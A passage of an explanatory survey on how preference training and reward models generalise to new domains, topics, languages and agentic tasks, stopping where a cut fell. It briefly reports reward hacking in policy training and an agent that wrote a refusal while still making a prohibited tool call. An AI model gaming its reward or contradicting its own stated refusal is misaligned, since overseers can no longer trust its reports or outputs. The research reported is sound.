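# How far the alignment of language models carries over to new tasks, and what the diversity and source of preference data contribute

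## How preference training works and what counts as a new domain

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers of systems such as ChatGPT then train the model further so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. They call this phase post-training. Alignment is the aim of making a model behave as people want.

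Alignment relies heavily on comparisons. A person or another model reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards answers like those marked better. The comparisons cover only some requests, some languages and some people's judgements, but users can type anything. The developer therefore depends on the model generalising to requests the comparisons don't cover.

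### From predicting text to answering questions

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, compares the responses of a pretrained and a post-trained model to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, calendar entries and scraps of search-page text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

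The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but the examples are conversations and only the assistant's words count towards the loss. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as imitation, in which a model can learn to copy good summaries without anyone having defined what makes a summary good. Preference training is meant to infer the goal behind people's choices and optimise the model for it, which helps when nobody can write the goal down, as with a funny reply.

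OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for learning preferences and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning that followed. Recipes have since grown far larger, and post-training now combines preference training with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

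### Reward models and reinforcement learning

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, the preferred one $y_w$ and the dispreferred one $y_l$. The label is relative: both responses may be wrong, and one is still better. To turn such labels into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the difference between their scores:

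$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point and 95% when it leads by three. Adding the same amount to every score for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. A score of 4 on a cooking question therefore need not mean the same quality as a 4 on a legal one.

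A reward model is a network, usually a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number, that learns these scores from the data. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m_\phi)\big], \qquad m_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $m_\phi$ is the preferred response's lead in score, $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. A pair that the network ranks correctly by two points costs 0.13, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by two points costs 2.13.

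Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to write responses that score highly:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, has parameters $\theta$ and assigns a probability to every possible response. Only the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$ are used here, because the model generates the responses itself. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and equals zero when they match, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized.

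Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty weakens as $\beta$ gets smaller. At the optimum, a one-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against its rival by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty limits how far a mistaken score can move the model but does not correct the mistake. Chaudhari and colleagues expect mistakes on inputs unlike those in the feedback data, because there is little data and the possible prompts are practically endless.

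The relevant studies mostly use two algorithms for this optimisation. One, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses from the model, scores them, and makes a token more likely when the outcome is better than a separate value network predicted and less likely when it is worse. PPO also clips each update, so that a token whose probability has already moved a set distance in the desired direction gets no further push from that batch.

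Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and measures how well each one did by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It keeps PPO's clipping and usually puts the KL penalty directly into the loss.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the separate reward model is dispensable. The RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which each response's probability equals its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

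$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible responses, but it depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

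$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat m_\theta)\big], \qquad \hat m_\theta = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward, and $\hat m_\theta$ is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the other response's. A response scores well if training has made it more probable, and some developers use this score to label new pairs. Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other. The implied chance that a judge agrees with the label is still only 53%, so further training on the pair would still reduce the loss by increasing $\hat m_\theta$.

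DPO and RLHF start from the same objective but can produce different models. The DPO loss depends only on the responses in the preference pairs, so two models can do equally well on it and still differ on all other responses. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical tutorial, gives this as a reason to expect problems with DPO when the preference data have narrow coverage. RLHF trains on new responses from the current model, called on-policy responses, which the reward model scores during training. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, many of which may be off-policy, meaning that they didn't come from the current model. The tutorial's argument favours RLHF only to the extent that the reward model scores on-policy responses accurately.

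### Six ways for a domain to be new

The preference data cover a source domain, and researchers test the trained model on a target domain. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of several hundred experiments on language systems, notes that "domain" has no precise definition and usually refers to texts that share a topic or style. "Out-of-domain" therefore means little unless researchers state what has changed between the source and the target.

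A new domain may differ from the training data in topic. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on one for cooks. The site and the question-and-answer form stayed the same. Another of their tests changes more at once, going from summaries of informal Reddit posts to highlights of news articles. A change of task goes further, as when a model trained on preferences about summaries is tested on writing code. A change of language may leave the request and the standard for a good answer the same, even though every word is different. Difficulty can also change, for example from three-step plans in training to five-step plans in the test. The test may be an agentic task, where a model trained in chat has to act through tools over several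 steps. The value at stake can change too. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how far they then followed others.

These shifts require different things of a model, so success under one is weak evidence of success under another. The most useful distinction, from the 2022 review, is between covariate shift and label shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs are new, but the right judgement about any given input is unchanged. Under label shift, the same input calls for a different judgement. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint when said about software but praise when said about mascara. A model can handle covariate shift by applying what it learned more widely. Under label shift, learning the source preferences more thoroughly does not help and may do harm, since a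 cook may not want the derivation that engineers reward. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that even when the topic stays the same, the people who judge the finished model may differ from the people whose choices trained it.

There is direct evidence that models can generalize to one kind of new domain and not to another. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on 802 easier problems improved on harder ones under every training method except plain SFT. Transfer to a different representation of the same procedures was close to zero or negative. The models were learning procedures rather than preferences, so the result applies to alignment only by analogy, but it is hard to see why preferences would transfer more evenly.

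Distance also matters within a single kind of shift, such as a change in difficulty. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted questions from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and found that transfer shrank as the gap between training and test levels grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. Good transfer to a level one step away is therefore little evidence of good transfer to a level five steps away.

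When a model moves from chat to tool use, it gains a second channel of output, and refusal can carry over to its text without carrying over to its tool calls. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports cases in which a model wrote a refusal and made the prohibited tool call anyway.

### Transfer gain and generalisation gap

Two numbers recur in this research, and they answer different questions. Transfer gain is the improvement on the target domain that training on the source domain brings. The generalisation gap is the source score minus the target score, measured on the same model. Some invented scores out of 100 show how they diverge:

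| | Source score | Target score | Generalisation gap | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 40 | 10 | – |
| After method A | 80 | 55 | 25 | 15 |
| After method B | 52 | 50 | 2 | 10 |

Method A raises the target score by 15 points but widens the gap from 10 to 25. A is still the better choice for someone who needs a model for the target domain. Method B has the smaller gap mainly because it improved so little on the source domain.

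This happened in the summarisation test of Karouzos and colleagues, where SFT and DPO on Reddit data raised Llama-3.1-8B from 16% to 58% on news articles while its gap grew from 29 points to 32. Nearly all of that gap existed before any alignment, so it cannot count as a failure of preference training. The choice of baseline also matters, because about 20 of the 42 points gained came from SFT alone, and comparing the final model with the raw pretrained model would attribute them to DPO.

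Liu and colleagues use a rescaled transfer gain, which divides the improvement from training by the largest improvement possible. On a 100-point scale, a ten-point gain counts as one fifth if the model started at 50 and two thirds if it started at 85. Studies that report rescaled gains are not directly comparable with studies that report raw point gains.

### What a preference dataset is made of

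A preference dataset consists of prompts, responses and labels. People or models can supply each part, so "human preference data" often includes parts that came from models. The examples below draw on Lambert, Karouzos and colleagues, and *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the parts of preference datasets separately.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
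| Anthropic's early assistant data (2022) | people | Anthropic's models | people |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit users |
| UltraFeedback | existing collections | a pool of models | GPT-4 |
| Magpie-DPO | a model | the model being trained | a reward model |
| Pseudo-labels of Karouzos and colleagues | existing target-domain texts | a larger teacher model; the original dataset | none: the teacher's response always counts as better |

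Preference data are human-labelled if people chose the better response, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, so the first two rows qualify. Data are self-generated if the responses, the labels or both come from the model being trained, and the difference between these cases matters.

He and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, varying the labelling, the choice of prompts and the choice of response pairs one at a time. Better labelling raised the average score across six benchmarks by 1.8 points, better choice of prompts by 1.1 and better choice of response pairs by 2.5. If a study changes all three together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from more diverse data.

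"Diversity" also has two meanings. Data diversity is variety in the training data, whether in prompts, responses, tasks, formats or the people who label. Output diversity is variety in what the trained model writes, which researchers measure by sampling many responses and comparing their wording and meaning. Diverse data does not guarantee diverse output. A dataset can cover thousands of subjects while every preferred response comes from the same teacher. Karouzos and colleagues found that a model trained this way opened about 10% of its news summaries with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of summaries written by people.

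### How researchers keep score

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, now usually another language model, prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. Judges can overlook that a response is in the wrong style for its domain. In the cooking test, Karouzos and colleagues' standard judge accepted answers written in the style of an engineering forum. When they told the judge to penalise the mismatch, the win rates of models trained only on the engineers' forum fell by three to four points.

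Reward models are usually evaluated by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which they give the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy does not reliably predict how useful a reward model will be in training. He et al. compared a specialised reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench, a standard test, with a general-purpose Llama model that scored 84.0. Models trained with the Llama model's labels did better on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average.

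Safety studies often report the share of responses that an automatic filter does not flag as harmful, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *AgentBoundary* (2026), a benchmark of 2,787 families of tool-using tasks, therefore measures both how much authorised work a system completes and how much covert harm it blocks. None of the systems tested was consistently good at both.

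## Whether reward models judge well outside the domain they were trained on

In RLHF, human preferences affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. If wrong answers score higher in a new domain, reinforcement learning moves the language model (the policy) towards those answers, and more training moves it further. The KL penalty only slows this down. Any test of whether alignment carries over therefore has to start with the reward model.

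Developers routinely rely on reward models to judge well outside the domain they were trained on. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses prompts from Anthropic's early assistant data but does not train on the human labels. Instead, every response is scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an off-the-shelf, general-purpose reward model. The recipe then subtracts a penalty that grows with the length of the response, to encourage concise answers.

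### Quality and surface cues

A reward model can reduce its training loss by learning what people value in an answer, such as correctness, relevance and completeness, or by learning features that tend to accompany preferred answers in the training data, such as length or bullet points. Either way, it will rank most of the training pairs correctly. But if it relies on length or bullet points, it will misjudge answers in a domain where the best answer is short and plain.

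Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, observed both kinds of learning in one training run. Their reward models learned from votes on forum answers, where the longer answer usually had more votes. Very early in training, the model ranked 82% of held-out pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when they had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, while accuracy on the second rose slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. The models' choices also correlated with length more strongly than the votes did. That excess tended to shrink with more data and larger models, so some of the reliance on length seems to come from too little training.

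### What forum votes teach

The idea of learning general preferences from forums goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which trained reward models on StackExchange, Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on small datasets about summaries, everyday reasoning and ethics. The extra stage, called preference-model pre-training, clearly helped models above about a billion parameters with only 500 fine-tuning pairs, even though the forum data had little in common with the later tasks.

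Good-or-bad labels transferred better than rankings, by about five points at 500 pairs. Askell and colleagues suggested that a detailed ranking learned in one domain has to be unlearned in the next, and an experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation.

Wang and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, tried the idea again with far more data. For each forum post, they sampled two answers with different net votes and counted the one with more votes as better. They first compared Reddit, Quora and StackExchange, a group of professionally oriented question-and-answer sites. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each source, and another on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50, and includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for reference.

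| Benchmark | Quora | Reddit | StackExchange | StackExchange, maths board only | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 60.2 | 55.1 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| PPE-Objective | 57.7 | 59.4 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 60.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 75.4 |

PPE-Human records which answers people preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. PPE-Objective has questions in maths, code, science and instruction-following for which one response is demonstrably right. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness, using labels from GPT-4 with human checks. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, safety, and reasoning or code, and both include responses with deliberately subtle flaws.

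The reward model trained on StackExchange scored higher than those trained on the other two forums on all five benchmarks. It also beat ArmoRM on two of them, although it was trained on pairs of forum answers and the benchmarks mostly test chatbot responses. Wang and colleagues credit the quality of the data, which is plausible, but they didn't isolate its effect. The forums also differ in topic, in the kind of people who vote and in what earns a vote.

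The mathematics board is the more informative test because it narrows the topic but keeps the same forum. The model trained on it scored within two points of the full StackExchange model on four benchmarks and 2.5 points higher on RM-Bench, which has a maths section. Switching from StackExchange to Reddit lowered the score on RMB by 17 points. So a reward model can apply what it learned about mathematical answers to requests unrelated to mathematics, and the choice of forum seems to matter much more than the range of subjects.

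This is good evidence that the reward models transfer across topics, but not that they judge well in the new ones. The model trained on the maths board agreed with Chatbot Arena's visitors 63% of the time, which is not far above chance, and the model trained on all of StackExchange did no better.

### Where more data stopped helping

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked their loss on three groups of tests.

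The adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that reads well but contains a factual error, misses the question or leaves something out. On these tests, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size.

On the six objective tests, which have checkable answers, the results depended on the size of the model. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on basic coding and instruction-following but got worse on harder coding problems and graduate-level science. Only the largest improved on all six.

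The subjective tests used Chatbot Arena choices, expert ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's labels. More data did not lower the loss at any size, and in some cases raised it.

Style explains part of this. With more training, the models gave less weight to length and formatting, while Arena visitors and GPT-4 continued to favor longer, more heavily formatted responses. When Wang and colleagues adjusted statistically for length, lists, headers and bold type, the largest model beat the middle one except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. Even after the adjustment, additional training data didn't improve results, and they leave the reason an open question.

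The pattern fits the distinction between covariate shift and label shift. A factual error makes an answer worse on both a maths board and in a chat window, so learning to spot errors in one helps in the other. Whether a longer answer is better depends on the reader, so StackExchange votes, however many there are, can't establish what Arena visitors prefer.

Forum training also helped when it was followed by fine-tuning on ordinary preference data, mostly when such data were scarce. After fine-tuning on 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the 72-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.3% on RM-Bench's code section, compared with 60.8% without the forum stage. With a dataset of about 800,000 pairs, the gain was 1.3 points. Safety scores with the larger dataset rose or fell by less than two points.

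Wang and colleagues trained a policy with GRPO against reward models with and without the forum stage. Adding the forum stage raised the policy's score on their in-house coding test from 56.6 to 64.5 and on instruction-following from 61.2 to 66.2, while its score on AlpacaEval, a public chat benchmark, stayed near 91. So at least some of the reward model's improvement carried over to the policy.

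### Adapting to a domain without labels

Forum training relies on transfer happening by itself. A developer who knows the target domain often has plenty of text from it, just no preference labels, and Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, put that text to use. Their method, DIAL, adds a second output to the reward model. Next to the usual reward head sits a critic, which learns to give high numbers to source texts and low numbers to target texts. The language model underneath learns to make the critic fail:

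$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta,\phi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[d_{\theta,\psi}(x,y)\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the labelled source pairs, $d$ is the critic's scalar output, and $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the language model, the reward head and the critic. The formula omits a penalty that keeps $d$ smooth. The difference between the two averages estimates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of internal representations would have to move to match the other. As this distance shrinks, a boundary between good and bad answers that the model learned on the source data should also separate good from bad answers in the target data.

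Wu and Choudhury prove a bound to go with this:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{source}} + \tfrac{K}{2}\, W_1$$

The $\epsilon$ terms are the reward model's error rates, $W_1$ is the distance between the domains, and $K$ limits how fast the reward can change between similar inputs. The proof assumes a single true scoring function for both domains, so it covers new inputs but not new standards, such as those of a cook who dislikes the kind of answer an engineer prefers. Wu and Choudhury also point out that the model can bring the two domains together by a shortcut, without carrying over the concept that matters.

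DIAL was tested in four settings with a small model, Gemma-2b. The last column below shows the average results of reward models trained with labels from the target domain.

| From source to target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese (accuracy) | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Tidied-up Reddit posts to the originals (accuracy) | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
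| Ten labelled safety examples to the full dataset (accuracy) | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Fragments of arguments to whole essays (rank correlation with human scores) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.86 |

For the language test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated Reddit questions and answers, so the same answers remained the better ones. DIAL did as well on this test as training on target labels, which itself reached only 66%. In the safety test, the source and target came from the same dataset and differed only in how many examples had labels, so it tests how well DIAL handles scarce labels more than how well it handles a new domain.

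DIAL helped least on the difficult essay test, where the source texts ran from about 10 to 100 words and the essays from 200 to 600. It closed only about a seventh of the gap to a model with essay labels. A simpler baseline, which also trains the model to reproduce the preferred source responses, did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.562. This matters because people most need this kind of transfer when a task is too long or too difficult to label.

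*Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) describes an older method for preparing the reward model for unfamiliar domains. It uses meta-learning, or training on many tasks to do well on new ones. In each round, the method trains a policy on example answers from one training domain, giving more weight to answers that the reward model scores highly. It then checks whether the policy assigns a higher probability to the preferred response in each pair, and corrects the reward model accordingly. Applying the method to a new domain requires example answers but no comparisons between them.

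Jia tested this on 18 subject areas from Reddit, holding out three at a time. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting answers beat the Reddit users' favourites 67% of the time on average. The figure was 60% for ordinary PPO, with a reward model trained on the pooled source data and the same example answers, and 55% for supervised fine-tuning. All 18 areas come from one website, so the result covers only changes of topic.

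### Other languages, tasks and people

Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that how well reward models judge without special adaptation still depends on the language. *mR3* (2025), which presents a family of multilingual reward models, starts from the observation that existing ones do worse outside English. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that reward models handled cultural questions better in English and Chinese than in Thai and Vietnamese. Seven of the ten best models it tested were generative reward models, which write out a judgement before choosing.

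Overall performance has risen since. *CroCo* (2026) found that the Skywork model used in *Rufus-Air* beat earlier baselines on a version of RewardBench translated into 23 languages. However, translated pairs test only the language. They don't account for differences in the right answer, such as when a question about local customs is asked in Bangkok.

Results on new tasks are more mixed. *RM-OPD* (2026) describes a generative reward model trained on three specialist domains and tested on chat and writing. The model's score on ordinary chat pairs rose from 59.4% to 61.0% with the paper's method but fell from 59.4% to 58.1% with conventional reinforcement learning on a mixture of the three domains. On creative writing, the paper's method beat the conventional one by 5.3 points at choosing the best of several responses but scored 2.8 points lower on pairs.

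A reward model that can look up facts relies less on what it learned about a subject in training. *OpenReward* (2025) presents a model that retrieves evidence before judging long, knowledge-heavy answers. Trained on 27,000 examples, it clearly outperformed two established generative reward models on benchmarks from outside its training data.

Transfer was worst for records of agents at work. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a scorer trained to separate an agent's successful runs from its failed ones. It is measured by AUROC, the probability that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one, where 0.5 is chance. On runs by an unfamiliar model, the scorer reached 0.795 after training on one other model's runs and 0.835 after training on two, close to the roughly 0.86 it reached on familiar models. On unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than an untrained encoder, no matter how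 many benchmarks it had trained on. The scorer predicts success rather than preference, so it is only loosely comparable with the maths board, but the result is a reason not to assume that broad transfer in chat extends to agents. Anthropic's preference model also performed poorly as a filter for agentic transcripts.

Standards can also differ between people while the task stays the same. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers to personal questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. In each pair, one answer was written to meet what a particular user had wanted and the other to avoid it. Human raters gave the good answers about 4.9 out of 5 for fit to the person and the bad ones about 1.5, with much smaller differences in factuality and helpfulness. The best reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area.

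In the main test the reward models saw no information about the user, so they couldn't have known what that particular person wanted. They still did better than chance, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal wishes and what most people like. The rejected answers were also rated somewhat less helpful, by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which may have helped the models too. The benchmark shows that general quality is a limited guide to one person's taste, but it is weaker evidence on whether a reward model could learn that taste if it had the information.

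### Whether a good benchmark score means a good trained model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on *RewardBench* (2024) were correlated with worse results after RLHF. RewardBench, released months earlier, was the first widely used test to compare reward models on a fixed set of answer pairs. In 2021 Askell and colleagues had expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in proportion to the reward model's skill at recognising good answers. If that were so, a developer could choose the reward model that scored highest on such a test.

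*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for the original RewardBench. Most of its prompts are previously unpublished requests from real users, and in most sections the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four. The best model in its results averaged 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% on checking whether responses followed precise instructions. One collection of preference training data helped most with safety and staying on topic, another helped most with factual accuracy, and combining them gave the best average. For maths, the underlying language model mattered far more than either collection.

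Malik and colleagues then tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes several responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

PPO runs with 17 reward models all started from the same policy, Tülu 3 8B after SFT. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones did not improve the policy at all. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had a different base model from the policy's, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

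A reward model can be outside its domain even when the topic, language and task match its training data, because the policy's responses may not. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, using preferences simulated with one reward model as the source of truth. A reward model trained only on responses from a standard dataset ranked 76% of that dataset's pairs correctly, but 59% of the pairs made from the policy's responses. One trained only on the policy's responses ranked 63% and 66% correctly, respectively. The first would have scored 13 points higher on a benchmark, yet reward models with similar results worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking, where the score rises but real quality doesn't.

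Razin and colleagues also identified a problem that no accuracy score can reveal. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, while reinforcement learning also needs the scores to differ by enough. They measure this with the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy gives two responses with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.9 and −0.9, another 0.01 and −0.01. Both rank them correctly, but the variances of their scores are 0.81 and 0.0001. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3, so in this example the minimum time is about 20 times longer with the second reward model, other things being equal.

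In their experiments, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the standard dataset correlated at −0.51. The negative sign should be read with caution, because the comparison included a reward model they had deliberately built to be perfectly accurate but have low variance. Accuracy still matters in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model eventually misdirects the policy. Reward variance also depends on which responses the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the top-scoring one.

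Reward models can also reach correct verdicts by relying on surface cues. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. Lai and colleagues then examined the reasons behind the correct verdicts. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly picks the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training a 14-billion-parameter reward model on its reasons as well as its verdicts lowered this share to 29%, compared with 47% after training on verdicts alone, and policies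 trained with such reward models improved.

This is a plausible account of why reward models fail outside their domain, since a policy can produce bullet points far more easily than kindness. However, the direct comparison involves only two reward models, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. The reasons a model writes down may also not be the ones that produced its verdict.

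Better judging sometimes leads to better policies. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) compared ways of writing rubrics, the lists of criteria against which a model scores each response. It trained three small policies with GRPO, and the rubrics that produced the best judgments also gave the best results on three chat benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini applied all the rubrics, which avoided the changes of base model that had disrupted the PPO results of Malik and colleagues. The final judge was GPT-4.1, a close relative of the model that supplied the rewards, which may have inflated the scores of all the trained policies.

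## Whether a model trained in one domain does better in another

A policy has to write good answers in a new domain, which is harder than recognising them. OpenAI's InstructGPT was an early sign that preference training could help. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on demonstrations and comparisons from about 40 contractors, who worked almost entirely with English instructions. The researchers then tested the model on kinds of request that the data barely covered.

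### Instructions that were rare in training

When asked in French to write a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story ideas in French, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story. When shown a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

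Ouyang and colleagues offer only weak evidence that InstructGPT's training carried over to French and programming. They picked prompts to illustrate the behaviour and didn't measure how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, with careful prompting. The habit of treating a prompt as a request is probably what carried over, since the model had already learned French and programming in pretraining.

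The measured results involve smaller shifts. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

Some behaviour didn't carry over. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT suggested several reasons instead of challenging the premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that too few training prompts contained a false premise. InstructGPT also followed bad instructions. Its text was less toxic than GPT-3's when the prompt asked for respectful language, about as toxic when the prompt gave no guidance, and much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxicity.

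Training also made the model worse at some tasks outside the preference data, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning reversed most of these declines. A stronger KL penalty didn't fully reverse them and also lowered the reward.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

InstructGPT went through both SFT and RLHF, so we can't tell from its behaviour which stage was responsible. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of the two stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then compared the SFT model, best-of-16 sampling from that model, and a policy trained with PPO.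 To test transfer to another domain, they used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

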